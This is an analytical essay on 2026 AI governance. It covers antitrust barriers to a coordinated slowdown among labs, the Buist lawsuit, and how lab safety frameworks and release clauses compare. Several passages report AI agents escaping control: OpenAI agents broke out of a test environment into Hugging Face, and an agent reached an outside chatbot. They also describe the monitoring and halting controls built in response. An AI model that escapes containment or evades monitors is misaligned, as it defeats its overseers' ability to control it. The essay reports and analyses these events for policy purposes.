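Some critics objected to who was making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, so a slowdown that kept the labs in their present order would benefit the company, even if its chief executive's fears were sincere.

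### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Since almost any contract restrains someone's trade a little, courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff therefore has to show that competitors made an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably.

An agreement doesn't have to be written or even spoken, but similar behaviour alone doesn't prove one. Suppose a petrol station raises its prices and the one across the road does the same an hour later. Neither owner has broken the law if the second just read the first one's sign, but they may have committed a crime if they agreed on the new price by phone.

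The Supreme Court applied this distinction in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Customers had accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Court threw out the complaint because each company had good reasons of its own not to expand. Plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement before they can demand a company's internal documents.

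Courts can sometimes infer an agreement from the surrounding facts. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which listed all eight as recipients and asked them to impose conditions on rival cinemas, including a minimum ticket price. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without evidence that the distributors had spoken to one another, because each knew the plan called for joint action and took part in it.

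Once there is an agreement, courts use one of two main tests. They treat some agreements, usually including those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, as illegal "per se", meaning in themselves, and the companies cannot defend them by arguing that they were beneficial. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A coordinated pause looks like a limit on output, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

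Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason to agreements that limit output instead of condemning them outright. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites a 1984 Supreme Court case about televised college football, in which the Court took this approach because sports teams have to agree on rules to have a sport to sell. Courts may also hesitate to condemn a type of arrangement outright when they have little experience with it, as would be the case with a pause in AI training.

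### Why safety is a difficult defence

A lab that agreed to slow down would want to argue in court that racing was dangerous, but *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) makes that defense difficult. The society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless, low-quality work and endanger the public.

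The Supreme Court called the safety argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It did not need to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous, because Congress had already decided that competition was generally good for the country, and courts could not reopen that decision for individual industries.

This is awkward for the labs because the main argument for pacing is that competition itself causes the danger. Amodei writes of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". That may be correct, and the two-lab game shows how it could happen, but it is very close to the argument that the engineers made in court and lost.

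Felstead suggests that a court might treat AI differently because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not buying or selling anything. It's unclear how much this argument would help a lab. Harm to outsiders doesn't set AI apart, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The difference in scale is more persuasive, but the 1978 decision contains no exception for sufficiently large dangers.

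Labs that agree on tests have a better defence. Customers cannot easily judge whether a model is safe, so a common test could help them compare products and encourage labs to compete on safety. Courts do count this under the rule of reason, because it is a benefit to competition. Labs would find it much harder to argue that an agreement to release nothing until spring benefits competition.

### The better the pause, the clearer the agreement

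Alaga and Schuett have proposed a detailed scheme for coordinated pausing, which Felstead examines. Under the scheme, developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. They would resume once researchers had investigated the danger and safeguards met a set standard.

The legal risk depends on how the labs organise a pause. If each lab decides for itself under public pressure, the risk is small because there is no agreement. A contract among the labs carries the most risk. Each lab could instead sign separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one lab's model fails a test. That is easier to defend, particularly if the auditor is independent and the tests leave little room for discretion, but one lab's failed test would still stop another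 lab's work. If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

To hold, a pause needs commitment, notice, verification and some penalty for cheating. Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A vague public promise is safer in court, but competitors have less reason to rely on it.

### The complaint against four labs

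On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. In the case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the four companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country and are asking for an injunction and triple damages.

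The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, without leaked emails or inside witnesses. Their complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, the replies were the acceptance, and the confirmation was Chris Lehane's statement of September 15 that OpenAI was already working with Anthropic and Google. They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows intent.

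The companies can answer that praise for a proposal is not a promise to carry it out. Nobody outside the labs knows how much they supposedly agreed to slow down, or from what date. The work Lehane described was on a standards body and had begun before the essay. Asking for permission also suggests that the labs had not yet acted. Because a public invitation named a joint plan, *Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs more than *Twombly* does. But the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* then did what the letter asked. The subscribers would need similar evidence that the labs changed their behaviour, and OpenAI's pause after a containment failure is poor evidence of that.

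Next, the plaintiffs have to show a restraint on competition. They argue that the chief rivals harm consumers by agreeing that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce". If the labs did agree to that, the argument is strong, since companies compete by improving products as well as by cutting prices. The labs might reply that more time for safety work need not mean worse products, and that a court should examine the actual effects before condemning such an unfamiliar kind of agreement. They could also point to competitors outside the alleged deal, including Meta and the Chinese developers, which would gain customers if the four fell behind.

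The alleged injury is that slower progress makes a paid subscription worth less. The evidence for damages looks weak so far, because the plaintiffs sued six days after the essay, when few subscribers could have noticed a difference. That weakness matters less for the injunction, which a court can grant against a threatened loss. Damages could become large over a longer period. If 10 million subscribers each lost $1 of value a month for six months, the damages would be $60 million, which the court would triple to $180 million.

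The last premise is that safety does not excuse the agreement. Stan notes that the plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and under *Professional Engineers* they don't need to. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even warned that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules or an exemption. This is a small concession, because antitrust law generally does not punish companies for petitioning the government.

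The weakest part of the case is therefore the first premise. There was no public sign of a ruling or settlement by early December 2026. If the companies ask the judge to dismiss the complaint, as defendants in such cases usually do, the decision will probably depend on whether the September statements plausibly amount to a deal. A dismissal on that ground would not settle whether a real agreement to pause is legal.

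### Ways around the problem

The waiver that Amodei requested, which seems to be the simplest solution, would not prevent all antitrust suits. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can decide not to sue, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, such as those in *Buist*, still can.

A business review letter has the same limit. A company describes a specific plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it intends to challenge the plan. Labs could ask about one form of joint testing, for example, and get an answer before they start. The letter would reassure their lawyers, but preparing a request takes work and the answer covers only the plan described.

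The Justice Department and the FTC may also issue broader guidance. They published guidelines on collaboration among competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. They were working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Several submissions to the agencies asked for protection for joint work on AI safety. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, opposed the withdrawal of the old guidelines, so he may favour new ones. But in September he doubted the sincerity of AI companies that wanted both more regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

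Two existing statutes offer models for Congress. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of triple damages. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it does not cover a pause. Felstead would amend it to allow temporary limits that respond to a specific danger, under a transparent process that outsiders could review. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers a narrower activity but goes further, exempting companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information about cyber threats for cybersecurity purposes. A similar law for dangerous AI capabilities would protect warnings between labs, but not an agreement to stop development.

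*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. No exemption was law when the subscribers sued in September. The companies later apparently asked for more than Amodei's "narrow waiver". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" means protecting a business from competitors.

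Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already allows the government to sponsor an agreement itself. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence purposes. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it during the covid pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. An administration that considered runaway AI a security threat could try something similar, but Trump's hostility to limits on AI makes that unlikely for now.

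Government rules would solve the problem most completely. If a statute required every frontier lab to stop when a model crossed a certain threshold, the labs would not need to agree with one another. Elected officials would also decide the pace, which answers Karpf's objection. Felstead thinks this is the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

### What the antitrust experts preferred

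In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities needed special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from antitrust agencies. One expert wanted prompt answers to requests for business review letters, and warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

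Others disagreed with this middle position. One expert wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives. At least one was open to a formal exemption, saying that explicit coordination without an exemption or guidance risked "a slippery slope".

Respondents disagreed most sharply over what existing law can do. Several were confident that ordinary antitrust analysis could handle legitimate safety cooperation. Another replied that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids weighing safety against lost competition, and that agencies had neither the authority nor the expertise to do it. If this expert is right, guidance could reassure labs about joint tests but could not make a pause lawful. The Chamber did not name its respondents or publish a count, so the survey is better evidence of which arguments antitrust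 specialists find persuasive than of how many hold each view.

### Is antitrust really stopping the labs from sharing?

Antitrust law looks like a fairly small obstacle to sharing safety findings. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange jailbreaks under an agreement with antitrust safeguards, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, all without an exemption. A lab that tells a competitor about a flaw does not reduce anyone's output, and customers benefit when the competitor fixes it. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' demand for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

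Legal uncertainty still creates work for labs, such as the long legal preparation behind the Forum's agreement. In 2024, well before anyone sued, Anthropic asked regulators to say what safety coordination the law allowed. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may also explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models that were already public. That is possible, but a lab also has a commercial reason to keep an unreleased model away from its closest competitor. If antitrust were the main barrier, a favourable review letter would quickly lead to more sharing, but no lab has publicly said that it requested one.

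The antitrust risk grows as the information labs share gets closer to their business plans. Suppose one lab tells another that its next model can help design a pathogen and explains how it tested for this. The second lab can use the warning to check its own model. If the first lab adds that it will hold its model until March if the second does the same, it has proposed an agreement on output. Sharing a release date without that offer could also be a problem, because competitors who know each other's schedules can slow down together without explicitly agreeing to.

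Shared thresholds fall in between. The Seoul commitments let each company set its own limits and decide when to stop, so they carry less antitrust risk. SAFA might set one limit for everyone. That would be better for safety if the limit were strict, but it would carry more legal risk if it kept products off the market.

One of the Chamber's experts thought that a standard-setting organisation could work within current law. Congress has given some of these bodies the protection of the rule of reason, but only if they follow procedures that include openness and a balance of interests. A standards authority run by three labs, without Meta or the open-source developers, might not qualify.

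## Published safety frameworks and the conditions attached to them

Until SAFA or a legislature sets common limits, each lab decides how dangerous a model may become and records that limit in its safety framework. The framework also lists who can approve a release, but it usually omits a particular model's results, which companies report in system cards or separate risk reports.

### One danger, step by step

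Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing for release in the summer of 2026, reached the highest level in the company's framework.

A framework starts from a threat model, an account of how an AI system could lead to serious harm. A threat model for cyberattacks might start with the fact that breaking into a well-defended power company takes rare skills. If an AI model supplies those skills, many more people can attempt the break-in, and the model might also do it without being asked.

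The company then chooses a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, called High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. *Path to Astra*, also from OpenAI, explains that a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

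In August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. After more tests, it announced on September 1 that it believed Astra did, the first of its models to do so. No single score can settle whether a model could break into "many" protected systems, so someone has to make a judgement.

OpenAI had already strengthened its safeguards by then. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes a monitoring system that had covered all of Astra's work with tools since August 7. It samples the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model processes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Monitoring increases the computing power needed by roughly 20 percent. A lab with a fixed supply would therefore do about a sixth less work, which is a real disadvantage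 if its rivals don't run similar monitoring.

In the last step, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. It can't block a release itself. The company's leadership decides whether to accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

Outsiders may struggle to tell who does the work behind a safety framework. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

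After the Astra project reached the top threshold, OpenAI continued it and announced stronger safeguards for its release. Thresholds in most frameworks similarly set conditions for continuing, and work on a model stops only if the company decides that it can't meet those conditions.

### How seven frameworks compare

The frameworks change often, so the table gives each company's version and its date. Some terms may have changed since then.

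| Framework | Dangers with thresholds or limits | Condition for going ahead | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic**, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Explain in regular risk reports why the benefits justify the risks; delay the most capable models in two situations that depend on rivals | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and a trust |
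| **OpenAI**, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Sufficiently reduce the risk before release at High, and during development at Critical | Company leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
| **Google DeepMind**, version 3, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; AI that resists control | Pass an internal review of the safety argument before release | Internal safety councils |
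| **Meta**, February 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Withhold a high-risk model; stop developing a critical-risk one | Senior managers |
| **Microsoft**, February 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | Pause if it can't reduce the risk enough | Executive officers or people they appoint |
| **Amazon**, February 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Have adequate safeguards before release | Senior managers |
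| **xAI**, August 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control | Keep scores on chosen tests within set limits | Staff assigned to each risk |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although the company restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. A lab can be more careful than its framework requires, but outsiders then have no written rule to hold it to if it treats the next such model differently.

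xAI went furthest in using numbers. Its August 2025 framework set a limit of fewer than 1 answer in 20 to restricted requests, and less than 50 percent dishonesty on a test called MASK. Anyone who can run the tests can check the result, which isn't true of a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. However, a model that lies 49 percent of the time would pass. An exact threshold is only as good as the number in it.

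Anthropic publishes its own plans alongside its recommendations for the industry, and the two differ. One of its thresholds concerns AI that could replace the few hundred experts able to design new biological or chemical weapons, with possible consequences on the scale of covid or worse. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to steal or misuse it. For its own models, it promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting such threats. These measures may or may not achieve the result it recommends for the industry.

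### OpenAI's reviews and safety cases

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how a model gets from training to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes three stages: researchers train and test the model in isolation, staff use it for real work, and then customers get access. Before each move, OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, the company can halt training or withhold the release.

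The safeguards change from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust its ability to make a model behave well. Once staff start using the model, it can reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages and source code, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Because the company can no longer rely mainly on isolation at this stage, it tests beforehand whether the model tries to get around restrictions and whether monitors can detect such attempts.

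A review at this point fills a gap, since many AI safety promises apply only to public releases. It also gives OpenAI a chance to stop before a badly behaved model can alter the systems that train its successor.

The account also describes a control room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though the order may take much longer to come. In September, monitors noticed within 15 minutes that an agent had reached an outside chatbot, and a person started checking three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before the job stopped. OpenAI now halts such jobs automatically when it detects internet access.

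OpenAI wants the reviews to rest on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a lab claiming that a model can't leave its test environment would have to describe each barrier, report what happened when testers attacked it, and explain why a single flaw wouldn't defeat them all. A reviewer can then look for the weakest step in the argument, which is harder to do with a list of test scores.

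In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The reviews now exist, but OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn the practice into rules, and the standard of proof the reviews should apply isn't settled.

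OpenAI also runs these reviews itself. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at each stage and that the board's committee oversees it. Outside testers examine the most capable models before public release, but the report mentions no comparable outside test before staff start using a model.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

A release clause lets a company relax a safeguard if a rival releases a model without it, or if other companies don't adopt the same rule.

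OpenAI added a condition to its safety framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, the company wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes four limits on such a change. OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

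Google DeepMind's clause is looser. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It reasoned, sensibly, that some protections do society much less good unless every relevant company uses them. But the clause doesn't commit Google to announcing a change or to staying ahead of the least careful company.

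Meta built a similar condition into the thresholds of its 2025 framework, which depended on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already offered the same help, Meta's model arguably would not meet that condition, and Meta could release it without invoking any exception.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are stricter than its own plans, and the company says that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay a model in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their overall level of protection before proceeding.

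A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress in a way that looks likely to accelerate further. A model that is dangerous only because of its extensive knowledge of pathogens would not trigger either promise to delay, and neither would a situation in which three competitors are careful and a fourth is not.

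The two designs also differ when a lab is unsure what its rivals are doing. OpenAI stays bound until it confirms that a rival was careless, while Anthropic is free of the second promise until it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell. Labs see little of one another's internal work, so these defaults could apply in most cases.

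It matters even more if everyone copies the clause. If two labs each promise to be careful unless the other is careless, they start out careful and have no reason to change. If each instead promises to be careful once it sees that the other already is, both can wait forever without breaking a promise. In the stag hunt described earlier, they would be stuck at the worse of the two stable outcomes. Anthropic reduces this danger somewhat by promising certain protections regardless of what others do and saying it may pause even when neither situation applies.

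### Does a lone careful lab make anyone safer?

Anthropic argues for conditions because the danger depends on what all developers do. If one lab stops while others continue with weak protections, it argues, the least careful developers set the pace, and the lab that stopped can no longer do safety research on leading models or influence the others.

The strength of this argument depends on the safeguard. If five equally capable models are on sale and one has no filter against requests for help with a pathogen, an attacker will use that one, so a stronger filter on another adds little. The argument is much weaker for containment. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the harm came from OpenAI's own test environment. A rival with equally weak containment would have created a second danger without reducing the first. A well-designed release clause would cover filters but not containment,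 but OpenAI's refers to its requirements in general.

The claim about lost influence is harder to test. Almost any lab can say that the world is safer with it in the lead, and Zarkesh's account of Anthropic describes how that belief can justify compromises. OpenAI paused twice in 2026 and is still one of the leading labs, which is some evidence that a lab can keep its position through short pauses, though a year-long pause would be very different.

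The main danger of release clauses is that when one lab weakens its safeguards, others can use that to justify weakening theirs. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, and three labs are at 8 when a newcomer releases a powerful model at 4. Under OpenAI's conditions, the three labs could drop to 5, since they would still be more protective than the newcomer. If another company then appears at 2, they could drop to 3. The least careful company, which may have promised nothing, would in effect set the standard. Google's wording would not require the three labs to stay above that company's level.

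OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent some of this, but each lab can satisfy it by considering only the risk it adds itself. Suppose a careless company has created a 10 percent chance of disaster, and each of five others would add 2 percentage points by relaxing its safeguards. Each could call its own increase small, but if all five relaxed their safeguards, the total would be about 20 percent.

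Anthropic calls this reasoning "marginal risk analysis" and limits its use. When it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, must explicitly approve the risk report. If Anthropic judges that the industry's risk is high, it must also explain how it compared itself with its competitors and what it did to warn the public. These steps make it harder for Anthropic to use the argument quietly, but everyone who must approve it is still part of the company's own governance.

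Critics tend to overlook that release clauses could discourage rivals from cutting corners. In the repeated game described earlier, a lab that threatens to stop testing if its rival does can keep both of them testing. A clause with a clear trigger could work the same way, because a rival would know that any advantage from cutting corners wouldn't last. This works only if the rival values that advantage and expects others to notice, and carrying out the threat makes the world more dangerous. Release clauses are therefore a reasonable addition to penalties or regulation, but a poor substitute for them.

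### What Anthropic gave up in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, from the first version in 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put the necessary protections in place in time.

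Version 3.0 replaced this on February 24, 2026. The general promise to stop became a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic kept only the two conditional promises to delay. Reports that it dropped its promise to pause on its own are therefore broadly right, except that it still promises to hold back without waiting for others when it's clearly ahead.

Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was already partly conditional. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival was passing the same threshold without equivalent ones, but it then had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The 2026 rewrite made this exception the normal arrangement. One participant in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* described the change as a move from an unconditional to a conditional policy and called it "massive".

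Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it feared, in which a careful lab pauses while careless ones continue developing AI, "has not yet arisen". But it changed the promise because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has acted.

Anthropic also faced a more immediate pressure. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than it liked. This shows that the company was getting closer to the point where keeping its old promise would require a sacrifice, though not that it rewrote the rule to avoid one.

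The new version is stricter in other respects. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months covering the models it sells and certain powerful models it uses only internally. It must disclose when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and report whether it met them, though it describes these as public goals and not "hard commitments". Overall, Anthropic now promises to explain more but to stop in fewer cases. The explanations could help others respond to a danger, but they don't reduce it by themselves.

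In July, Anthropic made a technical but important change, clarifying that its research threshold refers to the overall pace of AI progress. The threshold would not be crossed if progress would have slowed by half without AI's help and AI only restored it to its former speed. It is up to Anthropic to decide whether the acceleration Amodei described in his September essay amounts to the doubling in the policy.

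### OpenAI's two rounds of changes

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). The April 2025 revision removed the Low and Medium risk levels, leaving two, and dropped persuasion as a category. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the changes as a sharper focus on specific risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible to be included. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit these criteria.

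In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found that argument unconvincing because the first version had described a hypothetical model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later. Removing the lower levels probably mattered less, since every advanced model would have reached Medium anyway, but thezvi thought those levels had been useful for tracking how quickly models approached the dangerous range.

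*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* compares the two versions and considers the new one better organised, with proper attention to misaligned models that a company uses internally, which the first version barely discussed. Its main complaint is that OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism still applies to the phrase "sufficiently minimized".

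OpenAI also said it would rely more on automated evaluations to keep up with faster product development. Critics thought standards were falling during this period, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports their view that OpenAI was trading safety for speed.

The second round began on August 18, 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and the first evidence about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were nearing or reaching levels that the framework had treated only as hypothetical. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed an approach beyond the existing framework. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller runs, and began requiring stronger evidence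 of good behaviour throughout training.

OpenAI made these changes to tighten its practice after a failure. According to Constantin, the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it underestimated what the model could do. A safeguard that is switched on only after tests find a danger will fail in the same way when the tests come too late or miss something. OpenAI now monitors every training run above a certain general level of ability, so it doesn't have to guess which model is dangerous.

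OpenAI had apparently not published the finished rewrite by early December 2026. Until it does, some of its strictest rules appear in announcements rather than in the framework, which makes it harder to tell which rules the company intends to keep. A separate document from May, described in OpenAI (2026), explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

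The table lists the main changes by direction.

| Revision | Looser | Tighter | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, October 2024** | Full assessments every six months instead of three | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Frequent deadlines left less time for thorough tests |
| **Anthropic, May 2025** | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None | Misuse by many users mattered more than theft by a few employees |
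| **Anthropic, February 2026** | No general promise to pause alone | Regular risk reports and published safety goals | A lone pause could leave the least careful labs in front |
| **Anthropic, April to July 2026** | Fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | The trust can demand an outside review; Anthropic must disclose that it made redactions | Growth of the company and sensitive material, for the narrower circulation |
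| **OpenAI, April 2025** | Persuasion dropped; release clause added | Covers misaligned models used internally | Focus on specific, severe risks |
| **OpenAI, August 2026** | None announced | Compulsory monitoring and more evidence during training | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's abilities |

Loosening a rule can be reasonable. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and said the extra days had produced better tests. A six-month interval may well produce better work than a rushed three-month one. The timing of the insider change is harder to defend, because it took effect eight days before Anthropic first applied that security standard to a model.

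### How researchers rate the frameworks

METR updated its comparison of safety policies in December 2025 to include twelve companies. It covers shared elements such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights, conditions for halting deployment or development, and rules on when to test. The comparison is a good guide to what companies have written about, but it doesn't rank their policies. Two companies can both be counted as having a threshold even if one sets it far too high.

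Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, tried to measure the quality of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries, grouped into identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. Twelve companies scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent.

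Almost all of the frameworks had the same three gaps. Companies did not put a number on how much risk they would accept, say which capabilities would make them pause development, or have a systematic way to look for dangers they hadn't thought of. The first gap explains much of the vagueness above. If OpenAI said it would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack, a reviewer could argue about whether a safeguard met that limit, without first having to guess what limit "sufficiently" implies.

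A low score does not prove that a company is careless. The company may do more than it writes down, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and nobody can yet calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe as confidently as engineers can calculate that of a valve failing. Companies might also invent precise figures to score better. But a company can meet the pause criterion without such a calculation, just by describing what a model would have to do before work stopped.

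The SaferAI scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's August changes. Anthropic's new reports and outside reviews would probably raise its governance marks, but dropping its general promise to pause should lower its marks in one of the areas where the researchers found the whole industry weak.

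## Reports on models, incidents and internal safety work

A safety framework describes what a company plans to do if a model becomes dangerous. Outsiders depend mostly on what the company publishes about its tests and accidents to learn whether a particular model has become dangerous.

### What the different reports contain

A company publishes a system card with a model to describe how it tested the model, what the tests found and which safeguards it added. The idea goes back to 2019, when Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards", short summaries of what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Today's cards are much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, runs to more than 200 pages. The two are the same model, but Fable, which anyone can buy, has stricter safeguards. The card covers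 weapons, hacking, honesty, attempts to evade oversight and the model's welfare.

Even a card that long can leave out most details of how the company built the model. Anthropic did not disclose the size, architecture, or training data and methods of the previous version, Mythos 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

In a periodic risk report, a company assesses all its models and safeguards together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of July 15, including some unreleased ones. One of them is apparently identified only as "Model 2". The public version is redacted. Because of the cutoff date, an internal model finished on July 16 might not appear in any public document for months.

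Incident reports describe something a model did that the company did not intend, and threat reports describe people misusing a model. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic published a threat report on five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, emphasised that the company had blocked these chats voluntarily. A threat report can only include the misuse a company caught, so these five cases could be nearly all there were or a small fraction. Knowing how many suspicious accounts Anthropic had looked at would help readers judge which is more likely.

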